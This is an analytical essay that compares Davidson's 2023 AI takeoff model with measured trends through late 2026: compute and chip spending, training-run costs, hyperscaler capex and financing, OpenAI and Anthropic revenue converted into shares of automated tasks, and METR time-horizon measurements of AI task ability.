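Effective compute has a unit, which is why Davidson built the model around it, but there is no reliable way to convert ECI points into OOMs of effective compute. If ECI points were proportional to OOMs, and effective compute had been growing 12x a year before April 2024, a 90% acceleration would mean growth of more than 100x a year afterwards. Measured growth in physical compute and estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency are far below that. Either reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have added a lot of effective compute that those estimates leave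 out, or an ECI point now takes less effective compute than it used to.

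## Whether investment followed the model's path

Physical compute has grown quickly because companies have spent far more on AI than Davidson expected. The 2023 model separates world spending on AI chips from the share of the world's AI computing power that goes into the largest training run. Davidson guessed that after wake-up, world spending would double about every three years, while the share would double or triple each year until it reached about 10%. He also capped spending on a single run at about 1% of world output. World spending has far exceeded his guess. The share has grown at roughly the pace he expected, but it started higher, so it has less room to rise.

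### World spending on AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (companies with very large data centres) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, according to a trend Epoch AI fitted to their accounts. At that rate, spending rises about fivefold in three years. Davidson's longer report had projected a fivefold rise in spending on AI chips over the eight years from 2022 to 2030.

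The pace continued in 2026. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, or 1.8 times the roughly $410 billion that the same four companies spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The increase also surprised professional forecasters. Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, The Next Web (2026) reports.

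Capex is a loose measure of what the model tracks, since some capex pays for buildings and some has nothing to do with AI, but chip sales provide a check. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows chip performance per dollar improving 1.49x a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth of about 1.7x a year in spending on chips, which matches the growth in capex. As an instantaneous rate this is 53%, compared with Davidson's 22%. It also exceeds the 20% to 45% growth typical of munitions output in the Second World War, one of the precedents he used.

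Growth of 2.5x a year is slower than in 2023, when the computing power sold grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its newest chips, called Rubin, by the end of its July quarter. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

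Even the slower rate, 2.5x (0.4 OOMs) a year, is high by the model's standards. It equals the model's growth rate for effective compute once the largest run's share stops rising, and that rate includes gains from better algorithms.

### The cost of a single run

Epoch AI's estimates of how fast the cost of frontier training runs grows have risen. In 2024 Epoch AI put the growth at 2.4x a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0x to 3.1x). Its *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, gave 2.5x, and its November 2026 dashboard gives 3.5x. In the model, spending on the largest run grows 2.1x a year before wake-up and 2.6x just after it. The older estimates are compatible with either rate, and the newest is above both.

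The level of spending was also ahead of the forecast. Davidson's path starts at $10 million in 2022, and the cost of the largest training run reaches $400 million around the end of 2026. OpenAI spent about that much on GPT-4.5, which it trained in 2024. Faster growth explains only part of the difference, because even growth of 3.5x a year would have turned $10 million into only about $120 million by 2024. Either Davidson's starting figure was too low or GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive for its time.

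Epoch AI estimated the $400 million by multiplying the likely number of H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price of a chip ($1.50 to $3 an hour). Middle values of about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour give $390 million. The lowest values give $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, though all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges.

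OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $1.8 billion going to running models for customers and about $5 billion to research and development. Epoch AI reached the $5 billion figure by adding the $3 billion that OpenAI reported for training to an estimated $2 billion for research. The final training runs for all the models OpenAI released in that period, including GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, cost about $500 million. The other nine-tenths of the research and development spending went to experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

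Like OpenAI, two much smaller Chinese developers spent a minority of their research compute budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock-market filings to estimate that final runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model whose cost is very uncertain, and leaving out that model's family lowers it to 12.2%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic performed than of the money spent, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

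This makes the 2023 model's key variable, the effective compute of the largest run, a weaker measure of the whole research effort. The two would still grow together if final runs always took the same share of the research budget, but that share changes. OpenAI used less physical compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

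A company's total computing power is a steadier guide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly 4x a year. Research's share fell from more than half in 2024 to about half in 2025, so research compute grew somewhat more slowly than the total. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. If half of that goes to research and a tenth of the research money goes to final training runs, those runs will cost $2.5 billion in total. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

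### The largest run's share of the world's chips

*AI in 2030* reports that the compute used in frontier training runs is growing 4x to 5x a year and the installed capacity of leading AI chips 2.3x a year. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that the largest run's share of the world's compute has been growing 1.7x to 2.2x a year. Davidson assumed 1.7x before wake-up and between 2.1x and 3x after it, so the observed range runs from his pre-wake-up rate to about the low end of his post-wake-up range.

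Some of the rise in the share comes from longer training runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI found that frontier runs had been getting 1.4x longer each year since 2020. It expected them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which developers would do better to start a new run with better chips and algorithms. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have already settled at around two months. If runs stopped getting longer, the share would rise by only about 1.2x to 1.6x a year unless developers added chips faster.

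In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI chips while it was in progress. A two-month run at that level uses only 0.4% of a year's computing. The share could still rise 4-fold (0.6 OOMs) before reaching the 10% cap by the first measure, or 24-fold (1.4 OOMs) by the second. When Davidson wrote, he thought there were 3 to 4 OOMs of room, and he expected 1 to 2 to be left in 2030. Developers were therefore already close in 2025 to the amount of room he expected in 2030. A share that doubles each year can't have risen that much in three years, so he probably underestimated the share the biggest run took in 2022, just as he may have underestimated its cost.

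A 10% share would also be hard for any company to reach at present. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, counting research, training and service to customers. OpenAI could use a tenth of the world's chips for one run only by suspending nearly everything else. The cap becomes realistic if the leading companies' share of the total grows, as it has been doing. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

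The other limit, 1% of world output, is a long way off. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so the limit is about $1 trillion for one run, or about 2,500 times the estimated cost of GPT-4.5. If the trends in *AI in 2030* continue, the largest run of 2030 will need a cluster of chips costing about $200 billion. Developers will also use the cluster for other work, so the cost assigned to one model will be in the billions. Runs would reach the 10% cap first, because a run limited to a tenth of the world's AI compute can cost 1% of world output only when all AI compute costs 10% of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected total AI capex to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during the year, or almost 1% of world output.

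### Whether wake-up has happened

In the simulation, spending speeds up when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Actual spending sped up well before AI reached that level. The sixfold jump in computing power sold came in 2023. In June of that year, Davidson judged that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks, based on estimates of the size of the AI market ($10 billion to $100 billion). Investors were responding to what ChatGPT and GPT-4 suggested might become possible.

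If wake-up means the change in investors' behaviour, it had happened by the end of 2023. If it means the 6% level of automation, we can't infer from spending whether AI has reached it, because the surge in spending began without it. Davidson had argued that impressive demonstrations could prompt investors to spend more before AI reached that level. The events of 2023 support that argument and are evidence against the 6% trigger he programmed into the model.

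Not every kind of investment clearly fits the period after wake-up. World spending on chips has grown faster than the model's rates for either period, the cost of the largest training run fits the later period better, and that run's share fits both about equally well. Spending on hardware research would be a better test, because its growth rate roughly quadruples in the model. Chip improvement is a poor substitute for that figure. Performance per dollar has risen faster than the model's 1.26x a year, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In Davidson's equations, hardware also responds slowly to new money. When annual research spending starts growing at 17% instead of 5%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10%. An improvement within two years of the surge must therefore have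 come mostly from earlier research or from changes in chip-makers' prices.

An early wake-up affects the length of takeoff as well as its date. In the model, investors start to raise the largest run's share at 6% automation, and much of that increase can still happen after AI passes 20%. If they start when AI can automate less than 1%, most of the increase may be over before AI reaches 20%. AI then reaches both thresholds sooner, but the rising share, one of the fastest ways to get from the first to the second, contributes less between them. On this point, the investment boom is evidence for an earlier and somewhat longer takeoff.

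### How long spending can keep growing

The hyperscalers paid for the first years of the boom mostly out of the cash their businesses generate. That cash has been growing about 23% a year, against 70% for capex, and Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that capex would overtake it around the third quarter. Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, would then be negative. At Amazon it fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to the first quarter of 2026. On the trend lines, capex would overtake operating cash at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. But The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported that both companies had negative free cash flow by late October 2026.

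If these companies could spend only what they earned, capex would grow by about 23% a year. Davidson's growth rate after wake-up is almost the same, at 25% when converted to annual growth. His guess was badly wrong for 2023 to 2026 but could be about right for the years that follow.

For now, investors are covering the difference. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five companies had raised $255 billion from new shares and bonds by June, more than twice the total for 2025. Younger companies can borrow too. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the programme. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's chips, which Anthropic will lease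 for five years, and lent $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but the loan terms suggest some caution about the longer run. Broadcom agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support to the data centres. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Both guarantors profit from selling AI hardware, so if demand for AI fell sharply, they would lose sales and have to honour their guarantees at the same time. That would make the next round of lending much harder to arrange.

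By late October 2026, the five hyperscalers had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and some unrelated items. It equals about four years of capex at the 2026 level, but it includes leases of up to 30 years. Commitments on this scale make a collapse in spending less likely, but they don't imply that spending will keep growing 70% a year.

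Revenue could support more borrowing. According to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales had reached an annual rate of $105 billion by August 2026. Yet growth of 70% a year soon becomes implausible, however it is funded. Starting from 1% of world output in 2026, AI capex would pass 8% in 2030 and 14% in 2031. Epoch AI similarly calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if global capex more than doubles every year. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. The 2023 model includes that feedback, but it becomes strong only late in the takeoff.

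Physical supply was already tight in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of the year, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry that couldn't meet demand even with record capital spending. Memory has grown from 52% to 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components since early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When supply is short, some of the extra spending goes into higher prices instead of more computing.

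Adding power takes longer than raising money. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that capacity sooner, the doubling time will lengthen to 11 months. Developers can partly avoid this limit by spreading a training run across several sites, and *AI in 2030* finds that neither power nor chip production clearly rules out growth on trend until 2030.

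### What happens when the share stops rising

In the toy version of the 2023 model, effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and by about 0.4 afterwards. The table uses measured rates to show how long a gap of 4 OOMs would take to cross if growth were constant and automation didn't speed it up. It includes two rates for algorithmic progress, Epoch AI's 3x a year and the 1.9x a year that Patel and Han found in small-scale experiments.

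| Conditions | Physical compute, growth a year | Years to cross, algorithms at 3x | Years to cross, algorithms at 1.9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share still rising | 4x | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Share fixed, chip spending up 1.7x a year | 2.5x | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Share fixed, chip spending up 1.25x a year | 1.9x | 5.4 | 7.3 |

All of these take less than the ten years that the 2023 model's rate implies if the share stays fixed, including the combination in which chip spending slows to the rate Davidson assumed.

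If the share stops rising, the speed also falls by less than it does in the model, where it drops by more than 40%. With algorithms improving 3x a year and chip spending still growing 1.7x, the speed falls by about a fifth, from 1.08 to 0.88 OOMs a year, because better algorithms and larger chip purchases make up more of the total. It could fall further than the table shows, because algorithms may improve more slowly when physical compute grows more slowly.

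The date of the slowdown depends on how one measures the share. If the share keeps doubling every year, it will reach 10% in late 2027 measured by the chips in use during a run, or in early 2030 measured by a whole year's computing. In Crox's central scenario, AI goes from 20% to 100% of research tasks between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, so by the first measure the slowdown would begin about halfway through that period.

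## What AI revenue implies about automation

Revenue is a more direct measure than investment of how much work AI has taken on, because customers mostly pay for what AI already does, while investors pay for what they expect it to do. Davidson used revenue this way in 2023, counting each 1% of cognitive tasks as about $0.5 trillion a year. At that rate, the market estimates he used corresponded to between 0.02% and 0.2% of tasks. He noted that AI might add more to output than it earned, and that he didn't know how reliable the estimates were.

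AI companies earn far more in late 2026, but the same conversion still gives less than 1%.

### What the leading developers earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its share prospectus (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI told investors that its revenue was $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). OpenAI's second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The approximate figures in the table come from the growth rates in these reports.

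| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.5 billion | about $5 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.8 billion | about $5.7 billion | about $10 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion | $27 billion |

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50%. Their combined growth slowed from about 75% to 48%. At 48% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year.

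That is the same rate at which the two companies grew in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter (You and Bye, 2026), puts their combined annual rate of revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. It then reached $105 billion by August, a pace of 7.5x a year. The autumn slowdown therefore ended an unusual spurt and returned growth to its 2025 rate, which was already very fast.

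Most of these figures are run rates, which extend a company's recent sales to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of pay-as-you-go sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12 and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report quoted in Willison (2026). For a company growing this fast, the result is far above its revenue over the previous year. The run rates in Epoch AI's *AI companies* database come from company statements and press reports, and Epoch AI warns against relying completely on any single entry. The quarterly results are more reliable, and multiplying the latest quarter by four gives $108 billion for the two companies.

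### Counting each dollar once

Adding up the revenue of every AI company would count much of the money more than once. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for the coding tool Cursor. Cursor pays about $60 of that to OpenAI or Anthropic for model use, and the model developer pays about $30 of the $60 to a cloud provider for computing. Together the three companies report about $190 of revenue, although the customer spent only $100. Subtracting what each company pays the next leaves about $40 for Cursor, $30 for the model developer and $30 for the cloud provider.

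Including chip sales in a total of current AI use would cause a larger error. Nvidia's annual revenue has passed $216 billion, according to IDC's *Do AI Markets Face a Circular Financing Problem?* (2026), which is more than customers spend on generative AI. Data centre owners buy chips to sell computing for years afterwards, so chip sales reflect expected demand.

The research firm Exponential View estimated that customers were spending about $175 billion a year on generative AI in June 2026, after tracing payments between the main companies to avoid counting the same money twice. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups.

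The two companies also count sales through cloud partners differently. When a customer spends $1 on model use through a partner, OpenAI records about 20 cents and Anthropic records the whole dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If 25% of Anthropic's third-quarter sales had gone through partners on those terms, its $17 billion would have been $13.6 billion under OpenAI's method. Anthropic's method makes it look larger than its rival, but it is better for estimating automation, which depends on the full amount customers pay.

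Other published totals cover different things. Dubach, in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, compares four figures for 2025, from $37 billion for American companies' spending on generative AI to $1.48 trillion for all AI spending worldwide. Under Davidson's rule, the lowest corresponds to 0.07% of tasks and the highest to 3%. The highest figure would put AI halfway to the 6% that triggers wake-up in the 2023 model, but that result would largely reflect companies' equipment purchases.

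### From revenue to a share of tasks

The conversion divides a year's revenue by $50 trillion, roughly what the world pays for labour in a year.

| Amount | Dollars a year | Share of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI market estimates in 2023 | $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | $108 billion | 0.2% |
| All generative AI, June 2026 | $175 billion | 0.35% |
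| Wake-up in the 2023 model | $3 trillion | 6% |
| Start of the 20-to-100 span | $10 trillion | 20% |

The first row probably understates how much has changed. The 2023 estimates covered many kinds of AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning only $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024. Their revenue has since grown about fiftyfold.

Even so, revenue would have to grow another 57-fold to reach $10 trillion. AI could already be at the 20% mark only if it could add $57 to world output for every dollar customers now spend on it. The figure is $17 for the 6% mark and about $3 for the 1% mark.

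### Why the true share is probably higher

Revenue is a lower bound on the value of AI's work if customers buy it because it saves them more than it costs. A firm that replaces $100,000 of labour with $10,000 of AI adds only $10,000 to the industry's revenue, so converting revenue to automation misses nine-tenths of the work. Competition widens this gap by pushing prices towards the cost of running the models. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026, and Nolan estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, Anthropic's revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%, so lower prices explain little of its slowdown.

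Spending on an automated task also tends to shrink as a share of the economy, even though world output rises by the full amount. Davidson points out that this falling share is a standard result in economics, known as the Baumol effect. When machines make one kind of work cheap, people spend more of their income on the work that is still expensive.

Adoption also takes time, and many organisations haven't yet rearranged their work to use AI. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if AI stopped improving. They argue that if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion and progress stopped in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. That implies that, because of slow adoption, revenue at that point would be at most a third of what customers would eventually pay for the same AI.

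These allowances multiply. If full adoption would raise the industry's $175 billion by the same factor of 3.3, the total would be about $580 billion, or 1.2% of tasks. If AI also costs a fifth as much as the labour it replaces, the share rises to about 6%. The first factor is a rough judgement and the second is only an illustration, but neither is extreme. Revenue can't establish whether AI has passed 6%, but it makes 20% hard to believe, because the product of the two factors would have to be 57. Direct tests of what AI can do are a better way to narrow the range.

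### Why the true share could be lower

Some AI revenue doesn't come from automation. People use chatbots for entertainment, personal advice and questions they would never have paid anyone to answer. Companies buy AI to experiment with it or to train their staff for later models, and spending on a failed trial counts as revenue until the customer stops paying. DeLong notes in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* that customers spent about $30 billion on generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, and says that nobody knows how much of this reflects real productivity and how much is a bet on the future.

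AI companies also buy from one another, so their revenue can overstate automation even when each dollar is counted only once. A start-up may spend its investors' money on Claude to build an AI product that has few customers. That money came from investors who hope AI will succeed, not from a business that AI had made more efficient. The largest companies have similar ties. According to PitchBook (2026), Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also the largest parties to its revenue.

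Investors may be subsidising prices, too. Dina reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. Much of its spending goes to research, so the loss doesn't show that it sells its models for less than they cost to run. But if developers had to cover all their costs from sales, prices would rise and some customers would leave. Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15%, which suggests that demand doesn't depend entirely on subsidies.

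These problems might cut the estimate by half or more, but since it is only 0.35%, the absolute change would be small. The factors that point to a higher share could raise the estimate tenfold or more. On balance, the true share is probably above the estimate.

### Output and productivity statistics

If AI were already doing much more work than its revenue suggests, the effect should eventually be visible in world output. Using AI for 20% of cognitive tasks would raise output by about 10%, which would be clear in economic statistics. At present levels, an effect would be very hard to find. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose by about $88 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which is less than 0.1% of world output, while ordinary growth of 3% adds about $3 trillion. Even if every extra dollar of AI revenue came with five dollars of extra output, world growth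 would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points, which a change in interest rates or energy prices could easily mask.

National accounts also treat spending on AI services differently from spending on data centres. When a company buys AI services, statisticians subtract the cost as an input, so the purchase raises measured productivity only if the company produces more or spends less on something else. A new data centre counts as investment straight away, whether or not anyone uses it. Higher growth in a country that is building many data centres is therefore weak evidence that AI is automating work. Flat productivity is also weak evidence against capable AI, because it could mean that firms are slow to adopt it.

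### Revenue against the forecasts

Forecasters have predicted revenue better than many other things about AI. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7x during 2025, within the 3x to 10x range that Crox expected for the leading companies. The AI 2027 scenario's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was only slightly low.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a revenue run rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together at a little over half that, and the prediction looked like his clearest miss. The industry as a whole had passed $100 billion by June, and the two companies together had passed it by August. No single company had done so, since You and Bye put Anthropic at $65 billion at the end of July.

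The AI Futures Project links revenue to capability instead of time. It found that the leading developer's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, or

revenue multiple = 10^(ECI points gained / 15)

At the ECI's recent trend of 14 points a year, revenue would then grow 8.6-fold a year. The 20-point rise in the best score between November 2025 and November 2026 would imply a 21-fold increase. Over nearly the same period, the highest quarterly revenue of any developer grew about fivefold, from OpenAI's $3.5 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion. Anthropic's own revenue grew 12-fold. The comparison is rough, because ECI scores are uncertain and sales lag model releases, but the relationship between ECI scores and revenue seems to be weakening.

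The forecasters had expected this. They noted that their formula ignores profit margins and the share of computing power that developers devote to customers. They also assumed growth of 5x to 7x a year from mid-2026, even though Anthropic had grown about 10x a year for several years.

### Extending the trend to $10 trillion

The next table starts from revenue of $175 billion in June 2026 and assumes a constant growth rate. The two lowest rates would be a marked slowdown, 3x is roughly the two companies' growth in 2024, and 4.7x is their growth in 2025 and in the latest quarter. The last column shows how long revenue would then take to rise from $10 trillion to $50 trillion, which corresponds to all cognitive tasks.

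| Growth a year | Reaches $3 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion | Years from $10 trillion to $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | mid-2033 | mid-2036 | 4.0 |
| 2x | mid-2030 | spring 2032 | 2.3 |
| 3x | early 2029 | early 2030 | 1.5 |
| 4.7x | spring 2028 | early 2029 | 1.0 |

Growth this fast rarely lasts. According to You and Bye, technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue almost never double it in a year, and growth usually slows as a product matures and its market fills up. They describe a typical path in which revenue triples each year at first, then doubles, then grows 50% a year, and finally 20% to 30%. If the AI industry spent one year at each of the first three rates and then grew 25% a year, its revenue would reach about $2 trillion in mid-2030 and $10 trillion only in late 2037.

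That path would disappoint investors. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) compares several independent estimates and finds that companies need an extra $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to justify their spending. The paper estimates that this is five to six times current AI revenue on the most generous definition. By Davidson's rule, that much revenue corresponds to automating 5% to 6% of tasks. The investment already under way would therefore pay off at about the level of automation that triggers wake-up in the model, without AI having to reach 20%.

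OpenAI's history shows how an extrapolation can go wrong. Its revenue was $28 million in 2022 and grew more than tenfold after the launch of ChatGPT, passing an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. Another tenfold year would have taken it to about $20 billion by the start of 2025, but it had reached only about $5.5 billion. You and Bye suggest that the spurt of early 2026 may be similar, because coding agents had just become good enough for many people to pay for them. If so, revenue would rise in steps, and future growth would depend on how many more kinds of work AI becomes able to do.

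People who expected AI revenue growth to slow have been wrong too. Epoch AI extended Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue trends and projected that Anthropic would pass OpenAI in mid-2026. It called this method aggressive because such rapid growth often slows, and both companies reportedly expected theirs to. Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026, as projected.

A more basic problem is that $10 trillion is the value of the work, and AI companies may never collect that much. If AI cost a tenth as much as the people it replaced, the industry would earn $5 trillion a year from doing every cognitive task in the world. AI could then go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them before revenue reached the $10 trillion that supposedly marks the 20% point.

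The short spans in the last column are no better as evidence for a fast takeoff. They depend on the assumption that the last tasks are as easy to automate, relative to their value, as the early ones. In the 2023 model, going from 5% to 20% of tasks automated multiplies the value of automated work by four and takes 1.4 OOMs more effective compute. Going from 20% to 100% multiplies that value by five but takes 4 OOMs. To keep revenue growing at a constant rate, developers would have to add OOMs of effective compute about two and a half times as fast in the second stage as in the first.

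## How much software and other paid work AI can do

Direct tests of AI's abilities should show better than revenue how much work it could take over. But none measures the share of cognitive tasks AI can do, which is what the 2023 model uses. The tests cover a few kinds of work, mainly software, and usually test AI without the year of adaptation that the model's definition allows.

### The length of task AI can complete

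METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to complete them while it records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, which is often much less than five hours.

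METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put the best AI of March 2025 at about 50 minutes. That AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

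A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of 10x a year. The two endpoints imply slightly slower growth, about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, already estimated that horizons were growing 10x a year, up from about 3x a year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of compute spending. That slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026.

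A 50% success rate is too low for most employers, and the curve shows how much shorter tasks must be for AI to do them reliably. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, β is about 0.86. An AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure comes from the far tail of the curve, where the method is weakest. METR (2026) warned in a January note that its two-parameter curve doesn't fit the top and bottom separately, so better results on very hard tasks can lower an AI's estimated 80% horizon.

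### How far to trust the horizons

Long tasks are scarce because calibrating them takes many hours of human work. If specialists attempted each of 50 tasks twice, at 32 hours per attempt, the work would take 3,200 hours. When METR (2026) expanded its collection in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

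Within weeks, the best models could do most of the tasks in the expanded collection. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, but by March considered that much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, but it isn't a fair test of that forecast because it comes from harder tasks.

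The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for errors in the recorded times people took to do the tasks. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the true value of a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional.

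Multiplying the horizon by a given factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, instead of assuming a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in AI ability, but the later growth, which matters more here, required more.

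The largest doubt is whether the time horizons measured on software tasks apply to other kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking. It also tested tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at this kind of work, though. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

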